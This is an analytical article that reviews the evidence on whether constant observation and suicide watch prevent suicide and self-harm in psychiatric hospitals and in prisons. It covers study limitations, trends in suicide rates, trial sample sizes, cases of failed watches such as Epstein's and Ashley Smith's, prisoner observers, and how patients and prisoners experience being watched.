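Studies of individual patients, unlike ward totals, can record what happened before observation started. One such study examined the case notes of 522 patients on 84 acute wards in and around London, covering their first two weeks in hospital, when 16 per cent had a period of constant observation. According to Chu, the results suggested that constant observation may reduce suicide attempts among patients with a known risk of self-harm or suicide if staff start it on admission.

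Observation that starts after admission often follows an incident, and patients who have just had one are more likely to have another. Patients observed from admission have not yet had an incident on the ward, so the comparison is somewhat fairer. But staff still chose whom to observe, and only 7% of the sample, about 37 people, were under constant observation from admission. Because suicide attempts are uncommon, one or two more or fewer in a group that small could change the result. The finding justifies a larger study but is weak evidence of a benefit.

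In *Learning from prevented suicide in psychiatric inpatient care*, Bowers, Dack and colleagues analysed a year of hospital reports to a national safety agency about suicide attempts that staff had stopped on psychiatric wards. Chu reports that nurses doing intermittent checks often interrupted attempts. This is the most direct evidence that checking on patients can save lives, because staff found someone in danger and were able to help.

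It still doesn't show how many lives the checks save overall. Some of these patients might have survived without the checks, because someone else would have found them or they would have stopped. The reports also probably understate what constant observation achieves, since they don't include patients who made no attempt because a nurse was sitting beside them.

Chu also describes an older study in which fewer than 5% of patients on intermittent checks harmed themselves. Its authors took this as a sign that the checks were probably effective, but we can't tell whether the rate is low without knowing how many similar patients would have harmed themselves with no checks.

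### Violence and absconding

Hospitals also use constant observation to prevent violence and absconding, but there is even less evidence that it works for these purposes. In the study of 522 patients, absconding, violence and self-harm were the events that most often preceded constant observation during a shift. So a simple comparison of observed and unobserved patients would probably show more violence among the observed patients, whatever effect the observation had.

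Chu cites a 2006 systematic review that found no randomised trials of the methods wards use to contain disturbed behaviour, including observation. The available evidence came from case studies and descriptions of practice. Chu also warns that constant observation may make violence more likely in some patients, because losing all privacy can agitate someone who is already angry or paranoid. This is plausible, but researchers have not measured how often it happens.

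Bowers and colleagues mention one report of wards successfully using intermittent observation to reduce absconding. Constant observation should make it harder to leave unnoticed, since the observer can call for help as soon as a patient heads for the door. It is less clear whether constant observation reduces absconding over a whole admission, because a patient who dislikes being watched may be more eager to leave once the observation ends.

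### Why deaths under observation cannot settle the question

Chu notes that about 15% of the inpatients who died by suicide in the UK over a seven-year period were under some form of observation, and just over 1% were under constant observation. He thinks these figures, which come from the 2015 study of 124 deaths, suggest that "being observed does not protect against suicide".

Chammas, Januel and Bouaziz (2022) argue in *Inpatient suicide in psychiatric settings* that standard precautions are ineffective. They cite an American study of 76 inpatients who died by suicide, 42% of whom were on 15-minute checks.

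The deaths show that observation sometimes fails. To work out how well it protects people, we also need to know how many patients were under observation and how many of them would have died without it. The UK study counted 11 deaths under constant observation. The table shows how protective observation would be, given those deaths, under four sets of invented figures for the number of spells of observation and the risk of death in each spell without it.

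| Spells of constant observation | Risk of suicide per spell if unobserved | Deaths expected without observation | What 11 deaths would mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 2 | More than five times as many deaths |
| 20,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 20 | 45% fewer deaths |
| 100,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 10 | Almost no difference |
| 100,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 100 | 89% fewer deaths |

Better records could fill in the first column. The second column describes what would have happened to the same patients under different care, which nobody can observe, so researchers have to estimate it from a comparison group. Patients who are not under constant observation are a poor comparison group because staff have judged most of them to be at lower risk.

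The small number of deaths under constant observation does not prove that it works, because few patients are under constant observation at any one time, and we would expect few deaths among them even if it did nothing. The count also leaves out any deaths that observation only delays. Bowers and colleagues point out that constant observation may shift the risk to the period after it ends, or to the weeks after discharge.

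Even the total number of inpatient suicides can be uncertain. Chammas and colleagues note that the most widely quoted figure for the United States, 1,500 a year, appears to have been speculation. An estimate from national records put the number between 49 and 65 a year.

### The fall in inpatient suicide

Appleby and colleagues report that inpatient suicides in the UK fell by 45% between 2013 and 2023, from 120 to an estimated 66. Admissions also fell, but the rate per admission still dropped by 35%. Neither the number of suicides nor the rate has fallen further since 2020.

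Hunt, Baird and colleagues (2024), in *Psychiatric in-patient care in England*, found a similar pattern over a slightly earlier period. They measured suicides per day spent in hospital, which accounts for changes in both admissions and length of stay. The rate fell from 1.29 per 100,000 bed days in 2009–2011 to 0.75 in 2018–2020, a drop of 41.9%. Much of the drop came after 2015, when the rate was still 1.18. It fell to 0.87 in 2016 and 0.71 in 2017, but there has been no statistically significant fall since 2016. Between 2009–2011 and 2018–2020, the rate fell by 49% among men and about 27% among women, though the trend among women was not statistically significant.

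Several other changes at the same time make it hard to tell whether observation contributed to this fall. Hospitals made ward buildings safer, tried to stop patients absconding and placed fewer people far from home. Hunt and colleagues also suggest that mental health services may now treat a broader range of people, which could lower the rate without any improvement in safety. A general decline in suicide can't explain the fall, because the rate in the general population rose by 15% over the same period.

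Another explanation is that hospitals closed beds and moved the risk elsewhere. Chammas and colleagues cite a researcher who thought the decline in UK inpatient suicides was probably due to bed closures, with more deaths among outpatients instead. Hunt and colleagues tested this for England and found that the suicide rate in the three months after discharge fell by 29%, while the rate among people under home treatment teams, which care for patients in crisis outside hospital, did not change significantly. These results are evidence against a simple transfer of risk up to 2020. The question remains open because Appleby and colleagues have since found signs that suicides after discharge are rising.

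The location of the deaths gives some reason to doubt that observation was the main cause of the decline. Appleby and colleagues found that the share of inpatient suicides that happened on the ward rose from 36% in 2013–2016 to 47% in 2020–2023, so deaths away from the ward must have fallen faster than deaths on it. Constant observation mostly protects people while they are on the ward, although it can also stop them leaving. Better observation alone would therefore probably have reduced deaths on the ward the most.

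Among the patients in England who died, the share under medium or high levels of observation fell from 35% in 2009–2013 to 25% in 2016–2020. Observation may have become more effective, wards may have used less of it, or the fall may reflect the growing share of deaths among patients on agreed leave. Hunt and colleagues recorded observation levels only for patients who died, so their data cannot show whether wards' use of observation changed.

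For the same reason, the recent halt does not show that observation has stopped working. Patients admitted now may be more severely ill, because hospitals have fewer beds and reserve them for people in greatest need. More of those who died in the later years had several psychiatric conditions or were under 25. The law also changed in 2018 so that coroners in England and Wales need less certainty to conclude that a death was suicide, so the later figures may include some deaths that would not have been counted before.

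### What reviewers have concluded

For more than 20 years, reviewers have found little evidence that observation works. Simpson and Bowers report that a 2001 review by Bowers and Park found no controlled trials of constant or intermittent observation. In 2016, Chu found no convincing evidence that observation improves outcomes for patients, and only limited evidence that intermittent checks reduce self-harm. He also noted that the lack of evidence does not necessarily mean that observation is ineffective, which is sounder than his interpretation of the deaths under observation.

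The evidence for children is no better. In *Constant observation of pediatric patients at risk for self-harm and suicide*, Kiley, Volpe and colleagues searched for the best evidence on how to observe young patients safely. They found no high-level evidence and described the models of care that hospitals use as untested. A 2020 review of attempts to improve constant observation or reduce its use also reported little evidence that the practice works.

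Wider reviews of ward safety add little, because few researchers have tested observation. *Patient safety in inpatient mental health settings*, a systematic review, identified 18 papers on self-harm, only one of which tested an intervention focused on observation. That paper reported a reduction in self-harm. Nawaz, Reen and colleagues (2021), in *Interventions to reduce self-harm on in-patient wards*, reviewed 23 studies, most of which tested psychological treatments. They rated 17 of the studies as weak and only one as strong, and concluded that the evidence did not favour any particular approach.

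A more recent umbrella review, which summarises other reviews, has not changed this conclusion. It found 13 systematic reviews of interventions that included psychiatric inpatients, and rated 11 of them critically low in quality. The two good ones covered psychological and social treatments for self-harm, so they do not show whether constant observation works.

The evidence is hard to interpret partly because the quality of constant observation varies so much. Chu points out that if a study finds no benefit, we cannot tell whether constant observation has little effect in general or only when inexperienced staff do it. Existing studies rarely measured quality well enough to separate these explanations. City-128 did distinguish between constant observation with and without engagement, and neither was associated with self-harm. But nurses recorded the type of observation by ticking a box at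 the end of each shift, which is a crude measure of how well someone cared for a patient.

### What a trial would need

A randomised trial would avoid most of these problems. Researchers would randomly assign patients to constant observation or less intensive care, so that the two groups faced the same risk at the start. If fewer people then died in one group, the difference in care would probably be the reason.

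Chu considers the ethical objections to this apparently insurmountable, because some patients whom staff believed to be in danger would go without constant observation. A hospital could also be sued for withholding constant observation, even though nobody has shown that it works. Simpson and Bowers note that the courts have no doubt that failing to follow an observation policy can harm patients and amount to negligence.

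The ethical objection is strongest for someone who has just tried to end their life, and weaker when experienced staff disagree about whether a patient needs constant observation, or whether to reduce it today or tomorrow. Clinicians then do not know which choice is safer, and patients already receive different care depending on who is on duty. Trials on psychiatric wards are also feasible in general, since six of the 23 studies that Nawaz and colleagues reviewed were randomised.

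But even an ethical trial would have to be enormous if it measured suicide. Suppose that 5.7 in every 10,000 patients would die by suicide without constant observation, the average rate for UK admissions in 2013–2023, and that constant observation would halve this. Researchers usually want an 80% chance of detecting a real effect (the study's power), and accept a 5% chance of finding a difference when there is none. The number of admissions they would need in each group is approximately

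$$n = \frac{(1.960 + 0.842)^2 \times [p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}$$

Here $p_1$ is the risk without constant observation (0.00057) and $p_2$ is the risk with it (0.000285). The numbers 1.960 and 0.842 come from the 5% and 80% standards. The trial would need about 82,600 admissions in each group, or 165,200 in total. The figures from Appleby and colleagues imply about 152,000 psychiatric admissions a year in the UK, so the trial would have to include every one of those admissions for over a year.

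The study would need so many patients because few of them would die. The researchers would expect about 47 deaths in one group and 24 in the other, and with far fewer deaths they could not rule out chance as the cause of the difference.

In practice, a trial would enrol only high-risk patients. If their risk of suicide were ten times the average, or 57 in 10,000, the trial would need about 8,200 patients in each group, which would be difficult but conceivable for a national health service. However, only 43 in 10,000 high-risk patients died by suicide in the studies that Large and colleagues pooled, so researchers would have to select patients better than existing risk models do.

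The calculation also assumes, optimistically, that constant observation would halve suicides. If it reduced them by a quarter, a trial at the average level of risk would need about 385,000 admissions in each group. It would need even more if researchers assigned whole wards to one policy or the other, because patients on the same ward tend to have similar outcomes, so each adds less information.

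Researchers would need many years of data to distinguish the effect of a national policy change on inpatient suicides from ordinary variation, and other things would change in the meantime. When Scotland set out to abolish observation levels in 2019, for example, researchers could in principle have compared its inpatient suicide rate with England's. But the whole UK averaged only 87 inpatient suicides a year in 2013–2023, and Scotland accounts for a small part of the population.

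A trial that measured self-harm could be much smaller, since self-harm is far more common than suicide. It would have to account for observers noticing more incidents, perhaps by counting only injuries that needed medical treatment. It would leave the effect on suicide uncertain, because observation may prevent minor self-harm without preventing deaths. Still, it would give hospitals much better evidence than they have now.

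### The case for continuing to use it

There is no good evidence that constant observation works, but researchers have not ruled out a worthwhile benefit either. Doing so would require a fair and sufficiently precise comparison, which the ward studies do not provide. Their results are compatible with no effect, but also with constant observation preventing a good deal of self-harm on the wards that need it most.

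The clinical argument for constant observation is that a nurse within arm's reach of a patient can see an attempt begin and intervene within seconds. This argument does not depend on these studies, and few clinicians would leave someone alone who had just tried to end their life. Simpson and Bowers found no association between constant observation and self-harm, but they still called the practice legitimate and necessary in high-risk situations and warned wards against abandoning it because of their results.

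In *Study of effects of constant observation of psychiatric inpatients*, most patients felt they had benefited from constant observation, although they disliked the loss of privacy, and nurses agreed that it had helped most of them. Their views deserve some weight, particularly on whether patients felt safer, but neither group could know what would have happened without the observation.

The argument for constant observation is strongest for a short period of acute danger. If a suicidal crisis passes within a day or two, or treatment starts to work, keeping someone safe until then may save their life. Even if observation only delays an attempt, the delay gives staff time to help.

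The case for constant observation is much weaker for long spells and for patients selected because they fall into a broad risk category. Most people in such a category would not die by suicide anyway, so observation has less harm to prevent. A long spell may also make the patient more distressed or less willing to confide in staff, effects that an observer cannot see during a shift. A nurse can therefore be right that watching a patient prevented harm this afternoon, even if the ward's policy of watching many patients for weeks does little to reduce harm overall.

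## Suicide watch in jails and prisons

Jails and prisons also keep people under constant observation, usually in harsher conditions than a hospital would allow. A prisoner on suicide watch may sit alone in a nearly empty cell, wearing a smock, while an officer or another prisoner watches through a window. Research on whether this works is no stronger than it is for hospitals, but official investigations describe in detail how particular watches failed. They also suggest that a harsh watch can defeat its own purpose, because prisoners who dread the watch cell have a motive to hide that they are suicidal.

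### How a watch begins and ends

In the United States, jails mainly hold people awaiting trial or serving short sentences, and prisons hold people serving longer ones. Federal prisons all follow a single set of rules. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2011), medical staff screen new prisoners, and staff must put anyone they identify as at risk of suicide on suicide watch. As in hospitals, more people can start a watch than can end it. According to FindLaw's *Code of Federal Regulations Title 28*, only each prison's suicide prevention coordinator or a deputy can end the watch, on clinical grounds, when the prisoner is no longer at imminent risk or needs to move to a medical centre.

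The observers are staff or trained prisoners, whom the warden must authorise. They work in shifts, watch the person constantly and record significant behaviour in a log. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) described a July 2019 log, released by the Justice Department, in which two members of staff made handwritten notes at 15-minute intervals.

A federal prisoner who works as an observer describes the cell in an essay for More Than Our Crimes. The person on watch wears a smock instead of their own clothes, sleeps on bedding that, like the smock, is tear-resistant, and eats from disposable trays. A bright light stays on day and night. The observer sits at a large window, takes notes and talks to the person if they want to talk.

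Jails have no common procedure. Stijelja and Mishara (2022), in *Preventing suicidal and self-Injurious behavior in correctional facilities*, cite a national study in which most jails had a written policy on suicide prevention but only 20% had one that covered every part of a full programme. *Use of Inmates to Conduct Suicide Watch and Other Controversial Issues* (1995) describes jails that went much further than the federal rules, automatically stripping anyone who might be suicidal and putting them in an isolation cell, regardless of the level of risk.

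Prisons in England and Wales manage the risk of suicide through a process called ACCT (Assessment, Care in Custody and Teamwork). Any member of staff can open an ACCT plan. A case review, which should bring together staff from different departments, then decides what support the prisoner needs and how often staff must check on them. Under constant supervision, the highest level, a member of staff keeps the prisoner in sight at all times, often through a gate or a clear door. A case review also decides when to reduce this supervision. Some prisoners volunteer as Listeners, whom the charity Samaritans trains to give confidential emotional support, but prisoners do not act as observers. Staff may replace a prisoner's clothes with tear-resistant ones, though national policy treats this as exceptional.

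### Who is on watch when they die

Most people who die by suicide in American jails are not on suicide watch. *National Study of Jail Suicide* (Hayes, 2010) surveyed jails across the country about suicides in 2005 and 2006. Its publisher, the National Institute of Corrections, gives the following figures for 464 deaths.

| Suicide precautions at the time of death | Deaths | Share |
|---|---|---|
| None | 429 | 92.5% |
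| A check every 30 minutes | 6 | 1.3% |
| A check every 15 minutes | 24 | 5.2% |
| A check every 10 minutes | 1 | 0.2% |
| Constant observation, including by camera | 4 | 0.9% |

The last row includes people whom staff watched only on a screen, so at most four people could have had an observer nearby. The 1995 article on controversial practices called camera monitoring "popular yet deadly" and advised jails to use it only in addition to staff.

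Even a flawless suicide watch would have prevented at most 35 of the 464 deaths, unless jails had also put more people on watch or kept them there longer. Cain, a researcher quoted in Medical Xpress (2022), argues that isolating people on suicide watch must be insufficient, partly because most of those who die are not on watch. The conclusion may be right, but this fact is poor evidence for it, because everyone who died would be off watch if watch worked perfectly.

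Jails had identified many of the others as at risk at some point. Of those who died, 29.5% had been on suicide precautions earlier, during the same stay or a previous one, and staff had taken some of them off shortly before they died. A mental health professional had assessed 37.1%, and almost half of these assessments took place in the three days before death. But only 33.8% had reported a history of suicidal behaviour when they arrived.

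The 35 people on precautions often received little besides the checks. Professional standards call for a daily assessment of anyone on precautions, but only 20% had seen a mental health professional in the previous 24 hours. Hayes thought some died because staff missed checks, and others because 15-minute checks were too infrequent for someone in acute danger or because the cell was unsafe.

Prisons are no better than hospitals at predicting suicide. Hawton and colleagues found in *Self-harm in prisons in England and Wales* that most of the factors associated with self-harm had little power to predict suicide. The Justice Department's *Report on Actions to Reduce the Risk of Suicide by Adults* (2024) acknowledged that nobody had scientifically validated a risk assessment tool designed for prisons, so American institutions were relying on tools designed for the general public.

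### What prevention programmes achieve

The most encouraging evidence comes from whole suicide prevention programmes. Stijelja and Mishara found 24 studies of attempts to prevent suicide or self-harm in prisons and jails, and could combine seven of them to estimate the effect on deaths. The suicide rate fell by 65% after a programme began, with a margin of error from 45% to 77%. Adjusting for possible unpublished studies hardly changed the result.

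We cannot tell from the estimate how much of the fall came from watching people. Five of the seven studies tested programmes with several parts, and supervision of high-risk prisoners is one of ten measures that Stijelja and Mishara recommend including. The others include screening, staff training, treatment and better communication. A programme could produce the same results mainly by getting new prisoners treated sooner.

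Some of the fall might also have happened without the programmes. Nine of the 24 studies compared the periods before and after a programme, without a control group. A jail that usually has two suicides a year might start a programme after a year with five. If it has two the next year, the rate has fallen by 60%, although the programme may have done nothing. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. Stijelja and Mishara suspected that it had inflated their estimate, because some of the institutions had unusually high suicide rates beforehand.

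National trends are ambiguous in the same way as the fall in hospital suicides. Hayes reports that the suicide rate in American jails fell from 107 per 100,000 prisoners in 1986 to 36 in 2006. Jails trained more staff and screened new prisoners better in this period, but they also isolated fewer of the people who later died by suicide. The rate had risen again to 49 by 2019, according to the Justice Department. In federal prisons, where the rules require constant observation for anyone on suicide watch, the rate averaged 14.47 for 2019–2023, close to that of the general population. This difference can't be credited to the rules, because jails receive people straight after arrest, often intoxicated or in withdrawal, while most federal prisoners have already been in custody for some time.

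### Deaths after a watch has ended

Jeffrey Epstein, a financier facing federal sex trafficking charges, died by suicide in a federal jail in New York on 10 August 2019, more than two weeks after his suicide watch ended. Staff had put him on watch after an incident on 23 July, but Fortune (2023) reports that the watch lasted only 31 hours.

The jail's psychologists had decided that Epstein should share a cell, so that he would have company and someone who could call for help. According to the DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *DOJ OIG Releases Report on the BOP’s Custody, Care, and Supervision* (2023), his cellmate left the jail on 9 August, and staff did not find another one even though they knew Epstein was now alone. Staff were also supposed to walk round the unit every 30 minutes, but no one did so after about 10:40 p.m. They missed about 15 rounds in a row before finding him at about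 6:30 the next morning.

Staff had recorded rounds and prisoner counts that had not taken place. Prosecutors charged two employees with falsifying records and later dropped the charges under an agreement with them. Cameras in the unit sent live video to monitoring stations, but almost none of the cameras near his cell were recording. The Inspector General found no evidence contradicting the FBI's conclusion that the death was not the result of a crime.

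His death is better evidence about the step-down from suicide watch than about the watch itself, though some take it as proof that suicide watch fails. After ending constant observation, the jail required a cellmate and half-hourly rounds, but then failed to provide either. It is less clear whether the 31-hour watch was too short. A longer watch might have given staff time to learn more about him, but it could have lasted several more days and still ended before 10 August, when he died.

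The Inspector General also examined deaths across the federal prison system. Michigan Public's *DOJ watchdog finds 187 inmate suicides in federal prisons over 8-year period* (2024) reports that 344 federal prisoners died by suicide, by homicide or in accidents, more than half of them by suicide. The total includes suicides both on and off watch, so it does not measure how well watch protects people. The Justice Department's 2024 report described chronic staff shortages and said that prisons had strong suicide prevention policies but struggled to get staff to follow them. These problems affect prisoners both on and off watch.

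### Harm during a watch

In Massachusetts, by contrast, prisoners repeatedly came to harm while on watch. The state calls it "mental health watch", which at the time meant constant observation for some prisoners and regular checks for others. The Justice Department's *Notice Regarding Investigation of the Massachusetts Department of Correction* (2020) found reasonable cause to believe that the prisons were violating the constitutional ban on cruel and unusual punishment by supervising prisoners in crisis inadequately, giving them too little mental health care, and keeping them on watch for long periods in restrictive conditions. The department acknowledged that it was not a tribunal and could not make binding findings.

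According to evidence summarised by CommonWealth Beacon, eight prisoners had died by suicide since 2018, four while on watch and three just after coming off it. Officers assigned to watch a single prisoner constantly often fell asleep. One man harmed himself 21 times during 63 days on watch. In another case, an officer stood outside a cell for 45 minutes before intervening while the prisoner inside bled heavily. Some prisoners said officers had taunted them or encouraged them to hurt themselves.

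Over roughly a year, 56% of about 1,200 recorded incidents of self-harm took place in watch cells, which could hold only 1% of the state's prisoners. The rate of recorded incidents per prisoner in watch cells was therefore at least 126 times the rate elsewhere.

As on hospital wards, the ratio greatly exaggerates any harm from the watch, because staff choose the people most at risk and observers notice more injuries. But around 670 incidents of self-harm happened in cells meant to prevent it, which shows that watching often failed to stop it. The incidents also cast doubt on the assumption, common in arguments for constant observation, that a person who sees an attempt begin will step in.

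Ashley Smith, aged 19, died in October 2007 in a segregation cell at a women's prison in Ontario, Canada. She was on suicide watch, and guards were watching from outside her cell. Managers had told them not to go in while she was still breathing, and they waited too long. In 2013 an inquest jury ruled her death a homicide, which in a Canadian inquest means that other people's actions contributed to the death and does not establish criminal guilt. The jury made 104 recommendations, many of them about segregation and mental health care.

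The guards in her case were awake, close by and aware of the danger. More staff or shorter shifts would probably not have saved her, because the problem was the guards' instructions. In Massachusetts, investigators found several causes, including poor training, apparent indifference and lapses of attention. A prison therefore cannot judge how much protection a watch provides by counting the observers on duty.

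### Prisoners as observers

Constant observation takes an officer away from other work for the whole shift, so some prisons use other prisoners as observers instead. *Using Trained Inmate Observers for Suicide Watch in a Federal Correctional Setting* (Junker, Beeler and Bates, 2005) examined this change at a federal institution. After trained prisoners took over, those on suicide watch spent fewer hours on it on average, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.036).

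Perhaps people in crisis recovered sooner when they could talk to someone who understood prison life. Observers may also have given the psychologists better information, so the psychologists felt able to end a watch earlier. But a comparison of hours before and after the change cannot rule out the effects of other changes in the institution or its prisoners. A shorter watch is also not necessarily better, since staff can shorten one by ending it too soon. We would also need to know how often people harmed themselves during the watch and in the weeks after it.

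Stijelja and Mishara accepted placement on suicide watch as one way to measure suicidal thinking. By that measure, a prison that simply became more reluctant to put people on watch would appear to have less suicidal thinking. Their pooled estimate for suicide deaths does not have this problem.

*Prevention of Suicidal Behavior in Prisons*, a 2016 review, concluded with some caveats that schemes using other prisoners can reduce suicides and attempts. Their effect probably depends a lot on what the prisoners do. In *The Nightmare of Prison Suicide Watch, Where Watching Is All We Do*, an essay in *Filter*, a prisoner observer in Tennessee contrasts the job with an official description from 1995, when federal prisoners acting as "companions" had basic training in suicidal behaviour and empathic listening. The writer says the work has since become much more hands-off, and that most of the prison's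 jobs pay around 20 cents an hour.

The same prison is an example of how low pay for observers could change the use of suicide watch. According to Filter's *Prison Suicide Watch Was Once a Staff Job. “Inmate Observers” Are Cheaper*, staff did all the observing until 2019, at around $20 an hour. Prisoners now do it for less than $1 an hour, and the prison usually has about five times as many people on watch as before. Five prisoner observers together cost less than $5 an hour in wages, compared with around $20 for one officer.

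This is one prisoner's account, and the number of people in crisis may have risen for other reasons. But cheap observers could plausibly lead to more watches. Managers have a strong reason to ask whether a watch is necessary when it takes an officer off another post, and less reason when a prisoner can do the job for almost nothing, even though the person being watched still loses their clothes, privacy and company.

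Using prisoners as observers also gives one prisoner power over another. The observer who wrote for More Than Our Crimes says the person on suicide watch is at the "complete mercy" of whoever is watching. He took the job even though a friend questioned whether the process was humane.

### Hiding risk to avoid the watch cell

Staff usually learn about suicidal thoughts because a prisoner tells them. Prisoners can often guess what will happen if they speak up, and if suicide watch is harsh, they could reasonably decide to say nothing. In Massachusetts, someone who spoke up could lose access to books, a radio and time outdoors. They might get 10 to 15 minutes a day with a mental health worker, who sometimes spoke to them through a crack in the door. A lawyer for prisoners told CommonWealth Beacon that people widely described the watch as worse than solitary confinement.

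The same incentive affects people who are already on watch. A clinician deciding whether to end the watch relies heavily on what the prisoner says, and a prisoner who wants to get off watch has a strong reason to claim to feel better. Hayes found that 12.7% of the people who died by suicide in jails had promised staff not to harm themselves. Some may have meant it, but the promise was not enough to show that they were safe.

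Punishing prisoners for suicide attempts can make the problem seem to disappear. *Prison Suicide* (Hayes, 1995) quotes Zebulon Brockway, who ran a reformatory in New York State from 1876 to 1900. Brockway announced in the institution's newspaper that he would physically punish anyone who attempted suicide, and later wrote that this had stopped the attempts completely. He may have deterred some prisoners, but others surely had good reason to conceal an attempt, or their distress, from him. He could not have distinguished deterrence from concealment using his records.

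Researchers today face a similar difficulty, because a prisoner who hides suicidal thoughts looks the same in the records as one who has none. If that prisoner later dies by suicide, the death counts as off watch, and screening may appear to have failed when the prisoner in fact hid the thoughts for fear of the response. Researchers therefore struggle to estimate how many prisoners conceal their risk, although prisoners have a clear incentive to do so.

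A watch that stops more attempts among the people on it could still prevent fewer attempts overall if it leads more people to conceal suicidal thoughts. In a hypothetical prison, 100 people will attempt suicide unless staff intervene. A watch in a bare cell stops 80% of attempts by those on it, but only 30 people are willing to disclose their thoughts, so it prevents 24 attempts. A less restrictive watch stops only 60%, but 60 people come forward, so it prevents 36.

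Prisoners sometimes claim to be suicidal to get away from a threatening cellmate or a debt, and staff worry that more comfortable watches will encourage this. But that worry can also make staff dismiss real danger. Hayes describes a study of suicides in Kentucky prisons which suggested that some deaths may have happened partly because staff saw self-harm as manipulation. A prison could reduce the problem by giving frightened prisoners another way to move cells.

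### Isolation without observation

Prisons often impose other conditions along with observation, so it is difficult to know how much of the harm comes from being watched. A prisoner on watch may also be alone, undressed, idle and under constant light, and any of these could be responsible if that person gets worse.

One way to separate the effects of isolation from those of suicide watch is to look at people who were isolated but not on watch. In the 2005–06 jail study, 178 of the people who died were in isolation or segregation, but only 35 of all those who died were on suicide precautions, so at least 143 people died in isolation without precautions. In an analysis of 86 suicides in federal prisons between 1983 and 1992, about 68% of those who died were in special housing such as segregation, and all but one were in single cells.

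These figures don't show whether isolation made people suicidal, since prisons often isolate people who are already disturbed or in trouble. *Psychosis and self-harm in prison* cites Kaba and colleagues, who tried to address this in a study of New York City jails from 2010 to 2013. They found that people who had spent time in solitary confinement were about seven times as likely to harm themselves, after adjusting for serious mental illness, age, race and length of stay. Some had apparently harmed themselves to get out of solitary, which is still an effect of isolation but differs from the despair people usually mean when they call solitary confinement dangerous.

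The evidence against isolation is therefore much stronger than the evidence against observation, and in principle prisons can observe people without isolating them. The 1995 article on controversial practices recommended constant observation or close supervision in a safe room, with prompt help from mental health staff, and said that stripping and isolating people tends to make depression worse. The Justice Department's 2024 report recommended that federal prisons allow people on suicide watch more visits from families and lawyers.

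Massachusetts agreed to try something similar. Federal investigators had sought remedies that included less isolation and, where possible, an end to removing clothes and cancelling showers, according to Yu (2021). Under a settlement the Justice Department announced in 2022, prisoners in crisis are to have three daily contacts with mental health staff. Support staff are to interact with them during a watch, and prisoners who do not improve are to have access to a new treatment unit.

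The state has made these changes too slowly for researchers to compare self-harm in watch cells before and after them. Six people died by suicide in the state's prisons in 2025, and the corrections department asked an outside psychologist, Barboza (2026), to look for common themes in the deaths. A press investigation described in Governing's *Massachusetts Prison Suicides Raise Questions About Mental Health Care and Isolation* linked the deaths to isolation, drug use and inconsistent clinical care. In May 2026, Sharman reported in *Monitor Says Massachusetts Prisons Will Not Meet Settlement Deadline* that the state would not finish the reforms on time. The deaths are not a fair test of whether a less isolating watch is safer, because the reforms were incomplete and the count covers every known suicide, on or off watch.

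## Effects on the people watched, on staff and on budgets

Hospital patients' accounts are better evidence than prisoners' of the effects of being watched, because a patient under constant observation is not usually also alone in a bare cell. Most patients in interview studies disliked the loss of privacy, but many also felt safer. Their experience depended heavily on who the observer was and whether that person talked to them. Staff often find the work stressful. A hospital needs more than four full-time staff to observe one patient around the clock.

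### What patients describe

*Staff and patient experiences of decision-making about continuous observation in psychiatric hospitals* (Barnicot, Insua-Summerhayes and colleagues, 2017) draws on interviews with 28 patients and 31 staff at two psychiatric hospitals in inner London. The researchers sought patients with a range of diagnoses and both short and long periods of observation. Eighteen patients had been under observation because of a risk to themselves, six because of a risk to others and four for both reasons. More than half had spent over a week under observation.

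| Point raised in the interview | Patients (of 28) | Staff (of 31) |
|---|---|---|
| Observation invades privacy | 23 | 28 |
| It can keep people safe | 20 | 31 |
| It can increase the risk of harm in some patients | 14 | 26 |
| It goes wrong when staff decide without knowing or involving the patient | 22 | 10 |
| Staff stress affects decisions about observation | 9 | 28 |

The counts show how many people raised each point in conversation, not how many agreed with it in a survey, so the 14 patients who did not mention an increase in risk did not necessarily disagree. Since 23 patients objected to the loss of privacy and 20 valued the protection, at least 15 of the 28 must have held both views.

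Patients and staff differed most about what goes wrong. Most patients complained that staff made decisions without knowing or consulting them, but only a third of staff mentioned this. Nearly all the staff talked about their own stress, but only a third of patients did.

Patients found it hardest to have someone with them while they washed, used the toilet or tried to sleep. Some felt degraded or punished. *Suicidal Inpatients' Perceptions of Therapeutic and Nontherapeutic Aspects of Constant Observation* (Cardell and Pitula, 1999) reports similar complaints from 20 patients at three American hospitals, who had spent an average of 48 hours under observation. Ten of them called the lack of privacy the worst part. It particularly distressed two patients with a history of sexual abuse and two who experienced paranoia. Seven felt claustrophobic with an observer so close.

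Chu points out that patients may also take constant observation as a sign that staff do not trust them, which makes it harder for a nurse to build a relationship with them. One London patient was sure they were in no danger and saw no point in being observed. Suicide is rare even among patients whom staff consider high-risk, so many who say this will be right, but staff cannot easily tell which ones. Two of the American patients admitted playing down their suicidal thoughts to end the observation. Harsh conditions encourage such concealment in prisons, but it also happens in hospitals, where conditions are milder.

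Researchers, including Joseph Obegi in *Hazards of Using Constant Observation With Suicidal Patients* (2022), have also written that constant observation can itself do harm. Staff in London described patients growing angrier and more suspicious under observation. One patient hated the staring and said the pressure led to more self-harm. The patient may have been right about the cause, but was also acutely ill at the time.

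Hospital records are just as hard to interpret. *The prevalence of constant supportive observations* (Lambert, Chu and colleagues, 2018) examined a year of records from one NHS trust's secure wards. Patients had at least twice as many incidents per hour under constant observation as they did at other times. Most of the increase was in minor incidents, such as verbal abuse and damage to property. Observers may have provoked some of these, but Lambert and colleagues thought it more likely that patients were simply more disturbed at the times when staff observed them.

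Many patients were grateful for the protection. A London patient who had been afraid of their own impulses said "it saved me from myself". Four of the 20 American patients believed that observation had saved their lives, and 13 spoke very warmly of their observers. Others had mixed feelings. One London patient had fought against constant observation but felt that staff had given up on them when it ended.

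These studies show the range of experiences better than how common each one is. Staff helped identify the London patients, who had to be well enough to consent. Some of these patients remembered little because they had been heavily medicated. Patients who were too ill or too angry to talk to a researcher may have had worse experiences.

### An observer who knows the patient and talks

The most consistent finding is that patients' experience depends on the observer. Chu describes interviews with 18 patients from acute wards at three hospital sites. Staff had recently kept these patients in sight at all times. The patients, especially those who felt suicidal, felt safer and better cared for with a nurse they knew and who talked to them than with a stranger.

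All 20 patients in Cardell and Pitula's study valued observers who seemed hopeful and who treated them as individuals, starting with a greeting and an introduction. Seventeen said it helped when observers distracted them with conversation, cards, crafts or a walk. For 12 of them, the distraction interrupted their suicidal impulses for a time, and any impulses that returned were weaker. Ten said an observer's emotional support had made them less suicidal.

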